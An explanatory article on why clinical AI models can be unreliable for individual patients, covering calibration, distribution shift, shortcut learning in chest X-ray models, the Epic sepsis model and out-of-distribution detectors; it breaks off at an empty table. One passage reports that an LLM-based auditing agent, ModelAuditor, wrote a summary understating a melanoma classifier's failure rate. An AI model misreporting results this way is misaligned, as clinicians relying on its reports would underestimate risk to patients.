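# Why clinical AI systems can be hard to predict: unfamiliar inputs, accuracy for one patient, and explanation of a single output

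## What a model's output says about a patient, and what its reported accuracy covers

A clinical decision support system is software that gives a clinician a risk estimate, finding, diagnosis or recommendation about a patient and leaves the decision to the clinician. Programs that help doctors read electrocardiograms (ECGs, tracings of the heart's electrical activity) date back to the 1950s. Early systems followed rules that people had written. Many newer ones use machine learning, in which a program called a model learns from past patients' records which data went with which outcomes, then applies the pattern to new patients. Developers report how often a model was right across a test group, but that figure can be a poor guide to the one patient the clinician has to decide about.

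### Three kinds of system

A risk model takes entries from a patient's record, such as age, blood results and scan measurements, and returns a risk estimate, a probability from 0 to 1 that the patient has or will develop some condition. Hospitals use risk models to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An image classifier takes a picture and returns a finding. For example, it might flag signs of a collapsed lung on a chest X-ray so that a radiologist reads that X-ray first. A large language model, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, takes text and writes text in response. A doctor can type in a summary of a puzzling case and ask which diagnoses to consider.

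The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices for sale in the United States, keeps a public list of those that use AI. The update of 4 September 2026 contains 1,614 entries, according to *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), a guide by the consultancy IntuitionLabs. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* gives the same total. Annual authorisations rose from 226 in 2023 to 335 in 2025. Most of the devices work on images. Of the 181 authorised in the first half of 2026, 135 went through the FDA's radiology panel. The true number of AI devices is probably higher, because the agency compiles the list mainly from the public summaries of its decisions. The October 2023 version of the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Enabled Medical Devices* states that the list is not exhaustive.

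In that 2023 version, the FDA stated that it had authorised no device powered by a language model. The Medical Futurist makes the same claim for September 2026 in nearly the same words, so it is unclear whether anyone checked again. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked the public how it should assess devices built on generative AI, which includes language models. Meanwhile, any doctor with internet access can put a case to a general-purpose chatbot.

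FDA authorisation also does not mean that an AI device has been tested in a prospective trial, one that follows patients forward from the start of the study, or evaluated on patient outcomes. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registries and journals for every AI device that the FDA had authorised up to 5 December 2025. Of the 1,357 devices, 34 had a link to a registered prospective trial, and three had been evaluated on outcomes that matter to patients, such as death or readmission. For most devices, then, a clinician looking for evidence will find at best some measure of accuracy on past cases.

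### How developers test a model

Developers build a risk model or an image classifier from past cases whose outcomes they know. During training, an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs match the recorded outcomes as closely as possible. A simple risk model has a handful of these numbers, and an image classifier has many millions. A close match on the training cases is weak evidence that the model will work on new ones, because a model with enough adjustable numbers can fit each case individually, including details that are there by chance. For internal testing, developers therefore hold back part of the data, say 1,000 records out of 5,000, and run the finished model on those records.

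The patients held back for testing came from the same hospitals as the others. The same scanners took their images, and the same staff filled in their records. External testing uses patients from other hospitals, where a model can do worse because of distribution shift, which is a difference between the patients, equipment or practice it was trained on and those where it is now used.

Language models fit this scheme badly. Their developers train them on enormous amounts of text, mostly without known patient outcomes as targets, and a tester first has to decide what counts as a right answer. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) summarises the FDA's view that these devices accept open-ended inputs and can produce different outputs for similar ones, so nobody can test every input in advance. The agency is considering an approach closer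 to how clinicians are trained and credentialed, with benchmark tests followed by confirmation under realistic conditions.

### What the usual measures mean

In an invented example, a 58-year-old woman has a mass on one ovary. Her hospital's risk model uses her age, a blood marker and several ultrasound measurements to estimate a 0.14 risk that the mass is malignant. The hospital has set a threshold of 0.10, the risk at or above which it recommends referral to a specialist cancer surgeon. Her estimate is slightly above the threshold.

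Suppose the developers tested this model on 1,000 women, of whom 200 turned out to have cancer. At the threshold of 0.10, the model flags 180 of those 200 for referral, and that share, 90%, is its sensitivity. It leaves 600 of the 800 women without cancer unreferred, and that share, 75%, is its specificity. The other 200 women without cancer are referred unnecessarily, so only 47% of the 380 referred women have cancer. Hospitals accept this when missing a cancer does much more harm than an unnecessary appointment. A higher threshold would reduce unnecessary referrals but miss more cancers, so sensitivity and specificity describe a model at one chosen threshold.

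AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that the model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. A value of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Calibration is how closely estimated risks match observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 14% of the patients it assigns a risk of 0.14 have the outcome.

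A model can rank patients correctly and still give them the wrong probabilities. Suppose a faulty version of the model halved every estimate. It would still rank the patients in the same order, so its AUROC would not change. But the 58-year-old woman's estimate would fall from 0.14 to 0.07, which is below the threshold, and the hospital would no longer refer her. Her doctor could not detect the fault from a published AUROC of 0.90, even if it had been measured honestly.

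If the model is perfectly calibrated, an estimate of 0.14 means that about 140 of every 1,000 women who receive it have cancer. This patient's mass is already either cancerous or not, and neither a harmless cyst nor a tumour found at surgery would show that her estimate was wrong. Checking whether 0.14 was right requires the results from a group of patients with the same estimate.

### What an average leaves out

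The accuracy that applies to a patient depends on which group the patient is counted in. Suppose a system that answers yes or no is tested on 1,000 patients. Nine hundred are typical cases, and it is right on 855 (95%). The other 100 are unusual, perhaps because of a rare type of tumour or earlier surgery that changed the anatomy, and it is right on 45 (45%). Overall it is right on 900 of the 1,000 patients, and the developer reports an accuracy of 90%.

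The system is 95% accurate for typical patients and 45% accurate for unusual ones, so the overall figure of 90% is too low for the first group and much too high for the second. The unusual patients are a tenth of those tested but account for 55 of the 100 mistakes. On a yes-or-no question where both answers are about equally common, flipping a coin would be more accurate for these patients than using the system.

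The overall figure depends as well on who happened to be in the test. Move the same system, unchanged, to a referral centre that sees more of the difficult cases:

| | Typical cases right | Unusual cases right | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 855 of 900 | 45 of 100 | 90% |
| Referral centre | 570 of 600 | 180 of 400 | 75% |

The arithmetic is easy because the patients in the example are already sorted. In a real test, the testers may not have recorded which cases were unusual, or known which kinds of unusual cases would cause the system to make errors.

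In *Clinical AI tools must convey predictive uncertainty for each individual patient*, Banerji, Chakraborti and colleagues argue that this mismatch is a basic reason so little medical AI research has reached the clinic. They write that developers borrowed their methods from fields such as computer vision, where average accuracy is a sensible goal. Patients vary in ways that an average hides; women having a heart attack, for instance, present differently from men. A tool's average accuracy therefore doesn't give a doctor a dependable answer when a patient asks, "Are you sure?"

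A model's confidence in its output does not by itself show how likely that output is to be correct for the patient. Banerji and colleagues give the example of a model that reports 95% confidence that a patient's headache is migraine. This figure is an internal score computed from data the model has already processed, and a badly trained model can give a wrong answer a high score. To know whether to believe the 95%, someone has to check the model's calibration against real diagnoses.

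### Three questions about one output

The doctor looking at 0.14 first needs to know whether the model can handle an input like this one. If the patient's ultrasound came from a machine that none of the training hospitals owned, or if a previous operation had removed part of the ovary, the model would still return a number, and nothing about it would look odd.

Another question is how accurate the estimate is for her. With a threshold at 0.10, it matters a good deal whether the evidence puts her risk near 0.14 or is equally compatible with 0.06 and 0.25. The doctor may also want to know whether the model gave 0.14 because of her age, the blood marker, or a solid area that the sonographer measured inside the cyst.

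It makes sense to take them in that order. Any estimate of accuracy for this woman has to come from past patients who resemble her, so if the model's data included none, there is little to estimate from. If her doctor has already found that she should not rely on the 0.14, an explanation of how the model produced it is of limited use, except perhaps as a clue to what went wrong.

An answer to one of these questions does not answer the others. Suppose the sonographer typed 60 millimetres for a solid area that measured 6. An explanation may correctly show that the solid area raised the estimate, but the estimate will still be wrong. The doctor might catch the error by reading the explanation, but only if she compares it with the scan. Or suppose the training data held thousands of women just like this one, and 14% of them had cancer. Her case would be familiar, but whether she has cancer would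 still be uncertain. An image classifier may have been right on 98 of the last 100 scans of her type at her hospital, even if no one can say what in the images it responds to.

Robert Challen and colleagues described much of this for clinicians in 2019, in *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*. Their list of hazards included distribution shift and "black box" decisions, whose reasoning nobody can inspect. It also included what they called an unsafe failure mode, in which a system makes a prediction without enough information.

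### What clinicians ask for

In interviews with researchers, clinicians tend to bring up accuracy before explanation. Hughes-Noehrer, Channer and colleagues (2025), in *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications for computerised interpretation*, spoke to 23 British clinicians, from junior doctors to consultants, about software that reads ECGs. Most did not trust the software they had. One called it "wildly inaccurate", and several had learned from their teachers to ignore the printed diagnosis. A junior doctor recalled being "terrified" by a printed diagnosis of a major heart attack, which the doctor could not find anywhere in the tracing.

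The same people were hopeful about future AI, and most did not particularly want to know how an algorithm reached its result as long as its accuracy was high. Some pointed out that clinical judgement is also a black box, since an experienced reader of ECGs relies partly on instinct. An emergency doctor said there was already too much to attend to: "In clinical practice, I actually want to know less." A few disagreed because they thought explanations would show them where an algorithm was weak, or would let them reassure patients that the doctor understood the machine.

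These answers need careful interpretation. The interviewers defined explainability as a person's ability to comprehend fully every step by which an algorithm produces its output, which is a lot to expect during a shift. The participants did like a coloured overlay showing which part of the tracing the algorithm had used, which is a much more limited kind of explanation. The majority also made their answer conditional on high accuracy, but an average accuracy figure cannot establish that the algorithm is accurate for an individual patient. The sample was small and consisted of people who answered an invitation.

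Other studies have found roughly the same. *Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Kuo, Freethy and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 44 interview and focus-group studies, many of which asked about hypothetical systems. One of the reviewed studies, by Henry and colleagues, instead asked about a sepsis system already in use in an American hospital. The 13 physicians and 7 nurses were generally willing to trust it without fully understanding it. In another of the reviewed studies, by Bergquist and colleagues, radiologists, managers and engineers in Sweden tied trustworthiness to reliability and independent quality checks, but also to transparency. How much people want explanations therefore varies, and it may depend on whether they are imagining a system or working with one. Whether clinicians are right to do without explanations is a separate dispute.

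Mingels and Penders (2026) found a different gap when they reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The experts concentrated on technical characteristics and performance figures, while the clinicians wanted to know how to use an output and what to do next. For the woman of 58, that would mean knowing whether to refer her based on the output of 0.14 and what further test might change that advice. The clinicians also reported having little legal or organisational support for responding when an output was uncertain or wrong.

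## Finding out beforehand where a model is likely to fail

Developers and hospitals can search in advance for the patients, scanners and settings in which a model does badly. The results can help a doctor judge whether the model can handle a case like the one in front of her. Where to search depends on how the hospital using the model differs from the ones that supplied its training data.

### What can change between hospitals

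Let x stand for everything the model receives about a patient, and let y be 1 if she has cancer and 0 if she does not. Then p(x) describes how often each combination of inputs occurs, and p(y) describes how common cancer is. The probability of cancer among patients with a particular set of inputs is p(y|x), which a risk model is meant to estimate. Any of the three can differ at a new hospital.

Statisticians call it covariate shift when p(x), the distribution of inputs, changes but the relationship between inputs and outcome stays the same. Suppose most of the women in the ovarian model's training data were under 60, and a new hospital mostly sees women over 75. A given combination of age, blood marker and scan carries the same risk in both places, but the model's estimates for the older women may be poor because it had few of them to learn from.

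A change in p(y) is a prevalence shift. In the invented test of the ovarian model, 20% of the women had cancer. Suppose a hospital starts scanning every woman with mild abdominal pain, and only 5% of the masses it finds are malignant. Suppose also that malignant masses look just as they did before, and so do benign ones. The correction is then simple if we work in odds, the probability of cancer divided by the probability of no cancer:

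new odds = old odds × (new prevalence odds ÷ old prevalence odds)

The 58-year-old woman's old odds are 0.14 ÷ 0.86 = 0.163. The prevalence odds fall from 0.20 ÷ 0.80 = 0.25 to 0.05 ÷ 0.95 = 0.053. Her odds fall in the same proportion, to about 0.034, which is a risk of 0.033. The model would still estimate 0.14, and the hospital would still refer such women, although their risk is a third of its 0.10 threshold. As in the earlier example of the halved estimates, AUROC would not reveal the problem.

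Strictly speaking, p(y|x) has changed in that example too, but one number can correct for the change. Often no such correction exists. For example, a model might estimate the risk of dying from pneumonia. If a better drug arrives, patients of the same age with the same oxygen level die less often, and the drug may help some of them much more than others.

A hospital can detect a change in p(x) without knowing any outcomes, by comparing its patients' ages, blood results or images with the training data. A prevalence shift often changes the inputs too, since fewer cancers mean fewer suspicious-looking scans. But the hospital can't determine the reason from the inputs alone, because a change in the mix of patients could produce the same pattern. The new pneumonia drug doesn't change the inputs, so the hospital would detect its effect only from death records, which take time to accumulate.

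Shifts can occur within one institution. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a COVID-19 X-ray model on two sets of patients from the same institution. Its AUROC was 0.76 on the first set and 0.67 on the second, which extended eleven months further into the pandemic. The two periods overlapped, so the passage of time is only one possible reason for the difference.

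### How training produces a shortcut

Some failures begin in the training data. A shortcut is an image feature that predicts the recorded answers in that data but has no stable link to the disease. A model can learn to use a shortcut because doing so brings its outputs closer to the recorded answers, and the training procedure doesn't check whether the feature is related to the disease.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, traced one case in detail. They collected 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays, according to labels drawn from the radiologists' reports, but in 1.2% of those from the NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana.

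With rates that far apart, a model can improve its score a lot by recognising the hospital. Across Mount Sinai and the NIH, about nine in ten X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, while about eight in ten without it came from the NIH. In a random pair with one X-ray from each group, the pneumonia X-ray will usually be the one from Mount Sinai. A rule that ranked X-rays by hospital alone reached an AUROC of 0.861.

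The researchers then trained an image classifier on both collections. On new X-rays from the same two hospitals together, its AUROC was 0.931. Within each hospital's X-rays, where knowing the hospital doesn't help, it was only 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for NIH. On X-rays from Indiana, it was 0.815.

A separate model trained only to identify the hospital was right on all but 12 of 22,062 NIH X-rays. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. Most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify the hospital, so cropping out the token would not have solved the problem.

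This shows that a model could use the hospital, but not that the pneumonia classifier did. To test that, Zech and colleagues built new training sets, each with 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. They varied only how the cases were divided:

| Pneumonia rate in training | AUROC, same two hospitals | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% at both | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9.9% at Mount Sinai, 0.1% at NIH | 0.899 | 0.641 |

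As the hospital became a better clue to whether an X-ray showed pneumonia, the internal test result improved a great deal, but the result in Indiana did not. The Indiana figures are rough because only 39 X-rays there showed pneumonia, but the gap between 0.899 on the internal test and 0.641 in Indiana is far too large to be due to chance.

A more extreme case arose during the COVID-19 pandemic, when many developers took their COVID-19 X-rays from one collection and their X-rays without COVID-19 from another. A model could then label an X-ray correctly by detecting which collection it came from. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such a model in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Its positive cases came from an online repository of 408 X-rays, many of them cropped from figures in scientific papers, and its negative cases came from the NIH. The model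 lost half of its predictive performance when they tested it on X-rays from Spanish hospitals, and simpler models did no better.

They also changed images by hand. In one pair of X-rays, they swapped the left-right markers of a patient with COVID-19 and a patient without it. The model's predicted odds that the second patient had COVID-19 rose about a millionfold. Hardly any of 1,000 random patches of the same size had as large an effect.

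Testing at another hospital doesn't always expose a shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that models could also recognise a patient's sex in X-rays from new hospitals. If more men than women have COVID-19 in both places, a model that relies partly on sex to predict the disease will look accurate in both. A larger training set does not necessarily help either, as *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) points out. Another 100,000 images from the same two collections would have the same markers in the same corners, so a model could still learn to rely on them.

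### Equal scores, different models

Even when the data contain no obvious shortcut, models that rely on different features can get the same test score, so the score may not show which one the developer has. For example, women in the training hospitals who have a high blood marker usually also have a large solid area in the mass. Two versions of the ovarian model could therefore fit the data equally well and both reach an AUROC of 0.90, one relying mostly on the marker and the other on the solid area. At a clinic that sees many women with endometriosis, a benign condition that can raise the marker, the version that relies on the marker would send many of these women to a cancer surgeon unnecessarily.

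In a 2022 paper, D'Amour and colleagues called this problem underspecification. They trained copies of medical image classifiers that differed only in the random numbers used during training. The copies scored almost alike on ordinary test images but differed more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data. An external test therefore covers only the copy tested. If the developer retrains the model, even on the same data, someone has to test it again. Such copies can also disagree about one patient, which matters for judging how accurate that patient's estimate is.

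A model can work much better for some patients than for others with the same disease label. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest, and Zech and colleagues note that these tubes appear in many of the NIH X-rays labeled as showing a collapsed lung. Suppose 80 of 100 X-rays with this label show a tube, and a classifier detects the collapsed lung in 76 of those but in only 8 of the other 20. Its overall sensitivity is 84%, but it is 40% for patients who haven't been treated yet, such as those arriving at an emergency department. These numbers are invented, but the pattern could occur at any hospital that treats collapsed lungs this way, so testing at a second hospital might not reveal it. To find it, someone has to go through the X-rays and record which ones show a tube.

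### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic patient records, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Three years later, researchers at the University of Michigan published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They examined 38,455 stays at their own hospitals in 2018 and 2019, during which the model had calculated a score every 15 minutes. They counted a score of 6 or more as an alert. Their published figures give this breakdown:

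| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model had an AUROC of 0.63, a sensitivity of 33% and a specificity of 83%. Only 12% of its alerts were for patients with sepsis. Of the 843 patients with sepsis it identified, only 183 had not received antibiotics in time, so the alert added little for most of the others.

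Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. Most of the difference comes from what each side counted as a correct prediction, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to the moment a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a clinical definition and excluded scores produced after a clinician had intervened. One of them, Karandeep Singh, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but that its definition was not the clinically meaningful one. In the notation above, the developer and the hospital defined y differently. The model also used antibiotics as an input, so a patient's score could rise because a doctor already suspected sepsis.

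Evaluations of this first version elsewhere found AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026). The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of nine hospitals in which the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. Sepsis may be harder to pick out among patients who are already very ill.

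Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which each hospital can train further on its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems where both versions were running. The new version's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across sites, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. The new version was better at every site and on every measure, but more than 100 organisations were still using the old one in August 2025.

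To catch 60% of sepsis cases with the new version, one site had to set its threshold at a score of 14, and another at 37. A hospital that copied the threshold of 37 from another site could miss many more patients than it expected. At the thresholds that caught 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The model also gives no dependable score in the first hour unless a blood count is available. At Michigan, that left out 30% of the patients with sepsis. All four health systems had first trained the model on their own records, so the study doesn't show how the model performs at hospitals that skip this step.

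Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the second version at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, without showing its scores to clinicians. Over 198,494 visits, its AUROC was 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis they used. With the definition the model had been trained on, AUROC was 0.89 overall but 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department, who accounted for most of the sepsis cases. Two-thirds of the visits were by people the emergency department sent home, very few of whom had sepsis. As with the pneumonia X-rays, pooling groups with very different rates of disease made the model look better than it was within the group that mattered most.

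### Testing before use

To avoid repeating this history, a hospital should first write down which outcome it wants predicted, how it will recognise that outcome, and how early it needs the prediction. It can then check whether the developer measured the same thing.

The training data are also worth checking. The method in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses classifiers that each test for one image property, such as sharpness or contrast. If one of them can separate the COVID-19 X-rays from the rest, a model could use that property as a shortcut. The classifiers found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an open dataset from the computer science community, and none in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. The method can only detect shortcuts based on properties that someone has built a classifier for.

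The next step is external testing of the finished model. Testers should check calibration as well as AUROC, because a shift in prevalence can make a model's risk estimates wrong. The ovarian model, for example, gave an estimate of 0.14 when the true risk was 0.033. Testers should also report results separately by age group, sex, scanner and ward, which takes more patients than people tend to expect. If a test includes 20 women with cancer whose scans came from one make of ultrasound machine, and the model flags 18 of them, the measured sensitivity is 90%, but with so few women the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%.

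No test hospital will have every scanner or every kind of patient, so testers also alter the inputs. For the ovarian model, they could add 10% to every measurement or delete the blood marker, then count how many women cross the 0.10 threshold. For an image classifier, they can darken, blur or compress the pictures.

Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI*, automated this work for image classifiers with ModelAuditor, a program that runs on a large language model. The user tells the program where the classifier will be used. The program then chooses suitable accuracy measures and selects from 22 kinds of simulated change, runs the tests on a sample of images, and writes a report. An audit takes about ten minutes and costs about $0.50.

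In one trial, the user said that a melanoma classifier would receive smartphone photographs from rural clinics. In ModelAuditor's tests, modest changes in brightness cut the classifier's sensitivity from 0.59 to 0.47. The tool's written summary included a warning that the model "would miss every third melanoma" under typical clinic lighting. This understates the problem, since a sensitivity of 0.47 means missing more than half. The classifier did perform badly on a separate set of less carefully framed photographs, where its AUROC fell by more than 15%.

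ModelAuditor also recommends how to retrain a classifier to cope better with distribution shift. Kuhn and Buettner claim that these recommendations recover 15–25% of the performance lost under such shift, but their detailed results are hard to match to that range. On tissue slides from a hospital left out of training, retraining recovered up to 15% of the lost accuracy. The 25% seems to come from skin images, where it is the largest improvement in the Brier score (the average squared gap between the estimated probability and the outcome, 1 or 0), not a share of the lost performance. Even if the claimed range is correct, the gain is modest, since a classifier whose accuracy had dropped from 90% to 80% would climb back to about 82%.

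Before anyone acts on the outputs, the hospital can run the model silently on its own patients for some months, as Dutta and colleagues did, and compare the scores with what happened to those patients. Of these tests, this one is the closest to real use and the only one that covers the hospital's own equipment, staff and record-keeping together.

### Failures that nobody put on the list

Some errors occur because the model never receives a relevant fact. Suppose the 58-year-old woman's mother and sister both had ovarian cancer, but the ovarian model has no field for family history. An estimate of 0.14 may be correct on average for women with her recorded values but much too low for her. Adding 10% to her measurements would not reveal the problem, and the model could still show good calibration in an external test. A 2026 article in *Nature Medicine* used the term contextual errors for outputs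 that seem plausible but miss important information about the patient or the setting. Language models can make the same kind of error when a doctor's case summary leaves out something decisive. To look for such gaps, a hospital can collect cases in which clinicians overruled the model and ask them what they knew that was not in its inputs.

Every test described here began with someone suspecting a particular weakness. Kuhn and Buettner accept that simulated changes can never cover everything and recommend continuing to monitor a model once it is in use. A hospital can also check each new input against the training data as it arrives.

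Mount Sinai's X-rays show how easily people can overlook a weakness. Zech and colleagues found that a model could tell, with no errors in 6,254 test images, whether a portable X-ray came from an inpatient ward or the emergency department. Pneumonia was more common on the wards, so a model could have used the department as another shortcut, this time within one hospital. They discovered only afterwards, when they looked through the images, that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers and that the archive stored the emergency department's X-rays with black and white reversed.

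## Checking whether a new patient or image is unlike the training data

Testing in advance covers only the weaknesses that somebody thought to test. An out-of-distribution detector is a program that runs alongside a model in daily use and compares each new input with the training data. If the input is out-of-distribution, which roughly means too unlike the training data, the detector raises an alarm or withholds the model's output. Each detector defines "unlike" differently, and each kind misses inputs that another would catch.

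### Limits and distances

The simplest detector is a list of limits. For the ovarian model, it could reject an age of 580, a negative blood marker, or a record with no scan measurements. For an image, it could read the file's header and check that the picture is a chest X-ray from a familiar make of machine. These checks are easy to run, and staff can see at once why an alarm went off. They would not catch the solid area of 6 millimetres that the sonographer entered as 60, because many women do have one that large.

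Limits also apply to one value at a time. Suppose the ovarian model's inputs include the length and width of the mass. In the training data, lengths average 60 millimetres with a standard deviation (the typical spread around the average) of 20, and widths average 50 with a standard deviation of 15. Longer masses tend to be wider, with a correlation of 0.8, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The 58-year-old woman's mass measures 100 by 80 millimetres, so both diameters are two standard deviations above average. Another woman's mass measures 100 by 20, so its length is two standard deviations above average and its width is two below. None of these measurements is unusual on its own, so both women pass the range check.

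The Mahalanobis distance takes account of how measurements vary together. For two measurements x and y, expressed in standard deviations from the average, and a correlation r, its square is

D² = (x² − 2rxy + y²) ÷ (1 − r²)

The squared distance is (4 − 6.4 + 4) ÷ 0.36, or 4.4, for the 58-year-old and (4 + 6.4 + 4) ÷ 0.36, or 40, for the other woman. If the measurements follow bell-shaped curves, 99% of patients have a squared distance below 9.2, so a hospital might use that as its cut-off. The 58-year-old is below it, and about 11% of the women in the training data would be at least as far from the average as she is. The other woman is well above it, so she would be flagged. She may have a rare tumour with an odd shape, or someone may have typed 20 instead of 80. The distance would be the same in both cases, so someone has to look at the scan.

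Comparing images pixel by pixel works poorly, because two X-rays of one patient taken a few millimetres apart differ in nearly every pixel. Detectors for image classifiers therefore usually measure distance between features, the numbers that the network calculates from an image just before it produces its output. Training shapes those features to separate the network's possible answers, and differences that don't help with that can disappear. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then gave it pictures of dogs. The Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.537, meaning that a random dog picture had a 53.7% chance of getting a higher alarm score than a random familiar picture, barely better than guessing. Training hadn't required the network to tell cats from dogs, and its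 features for the two overlapped.

### The model's own confidence

A classifier already gives a probability to each possible answer, so developers often use the highest of these to detect unfamiliar inputs without building a separate detector. But an unfamiliar input often gets a high probability for one answer, rather than the evenly spread probabilities this method relies on.

A toy model estimates the risk of cancer from the size of the solid area alone. Its log-odds (the logarithm of the odds used earlier for prevalence) are −4 plus 0.1 for each millimetre. At 40 millimetres the log-odds are 0 and the risk is 0.5. At 60 they are 2 and the risk is 0.88. If someone types 600, the log-odds are 56 and the risk is 1 to more than 20 decimal places, so the model is most confident about a measurement that no patient could have. Training fitted the slope to masses of ordinary size, but the formula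 applies the same slope to any size. Many image networks consist of many such straight-line pieces joined together. Far enough from the training data in any one direction, only one piece applies, so their confidence usually rises in the same way.

A classifier's probabilities also have to add up to 1 across its possible answers. Li and colleagues give the example of a cat-or-dog classifier that receives a picture of an aeroplane. It has no third answer, and it can be confident if the aeroplane happens to have a feature that separates cats from dogs. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) describes a related weakness for ordinary photographs, which is that the top probability hardly changes when an image changes in ways that the classifier's score doesn't depend on. An X-ray could therefore look bizarre to a radiologist and still get the same probability as a normal one.

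Low confidence doesn't prove that an input is unfamiliar either. A woman can have the same measurements as thousands in the training data, yet a two-class classifier may give her a probability of 0.5, its lowest possible confidence, because half of those women had cancer. Li and colleagues found this pattern with photographs that contain several objects and so have more than one right label. Detectors based on the classifier's outputs separated these familiar pictures from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

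Some methods of detecting unfamiliar inputs don't make sense for certain risk models. *CURE-OOD* (2026) tested detectors on models that predict patients' survival over time from scans. Several common detectors, designed for classifiers, gave no reliable signal. They use a larger raw output as a sign of greater confidence, but a larger output from a survival model need not mean greater confidence.

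### Several models, or a model of the data

Another approach is to train several copies of a model and measure how much their predictions differ. Three copies of the ovarian model might give one woman 0.12, 0.14 and 0.17, and another 0.04, 0.14 and 0.55. The training data evidently didn't determine the prediction for the second woman. But similar predictions are only weak evidence that a case resembles the training data. Copies trained on the Mount Sinai and NIH X-rays could all learn to recognise the hospital and make the same mistake.

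Disagreement between copies of a model can become a worse detector of unfamiliar inputs as the training data grows, as Li and colleagues found in an experiment with a small classifier. More familiar data narrows the range of models that fit it, so the copies come to agree on all inputs, including unfamiliar ones that the added data does not resemble.

Density models seem closer to what a hospital wants. They estimate how common each kind of input is in the training data, regardless of diagnosis, so that rare inputs can trigger an alarm. Li and colleagues show how this can go wrong with an example in which each input is a single number. Familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0, and unfamiliar ones a bell curve centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect density model flags values far from 0 on either side. With the limit at 1.96, it flags 5% of the familiar inputs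 and catches 52% of the unfamiliar ones. A rule that flags only values above 1.64 also flags 5% of the familiar inputs but catches 64% of the unfamiliar ones. However, there would be no reason to choose that rule without knowing beforehand that unfamiliar inputs tend to have higher values.

With many measurements, the most probable input can also be one that never occurs. For example, a risk model might use 100 unrelated blood results, each expressed in standard deviations from the average. The squares of these numbers add up to about 100 for a typical patient, and to less than 60 for almost no one. If all the results are missing and the software fills each gap with the average, as software often does, the squares add up to 0. A density model and the Mahalanobis distance would both rate this empty record as the most ordinary patient possible, whereas a count of missing values would detect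 the problem.

### How many alarms are right

A fairly good detector can still produce mostly false alarms, because unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose 100 of a hospital's 10,000 inputs are unlike the training data. A detector that catches 60% of them raises 60 correct alarms and misses 40 inputs. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900, it raises 495 false alarms. Staff then have 555 alarms to check, of which about one in nine is correct.

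Raising the cut-off would reduce the false alarms but let more unfamiliar inputs through. Whether 555 alarms are acceptable depends on how much work each one creates. A sonographer can check a measurement in a minute, whereas having a second radiologist review every flagged scan could take up a large part of that radiologist's working week.

### Tests on medical images

*OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025), the most thorough comparison for medical images, tested 24 detectors on three image classifiers. One finds dividing cells on slides of tumour tissue, another identifies instruments in videos of gallbladder operations, and the third distinguishes healthy brains from brains with Alzheimer's disease on MRI scans. None of the detectors requires retraining the classifier.

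The most important results are for near out-of-distribution images, which resemble the training images but differ enough that the classifier's answer is unlikely to be reliable. These were slides of other kinds of tumour, some from dogs; images of instruments from other operations, including robotic surgery on pigs; and brain scans showing strokes or tumours, or CT scans instead of MRI. The last column of the table uses the same false-alarm rate as the calculation above, with 5% of familiar images wrongly flagged.

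| Detector | AUROC, tissue slides | AUROC, surgery | AUROC, brain scans | Unfamiliar images caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
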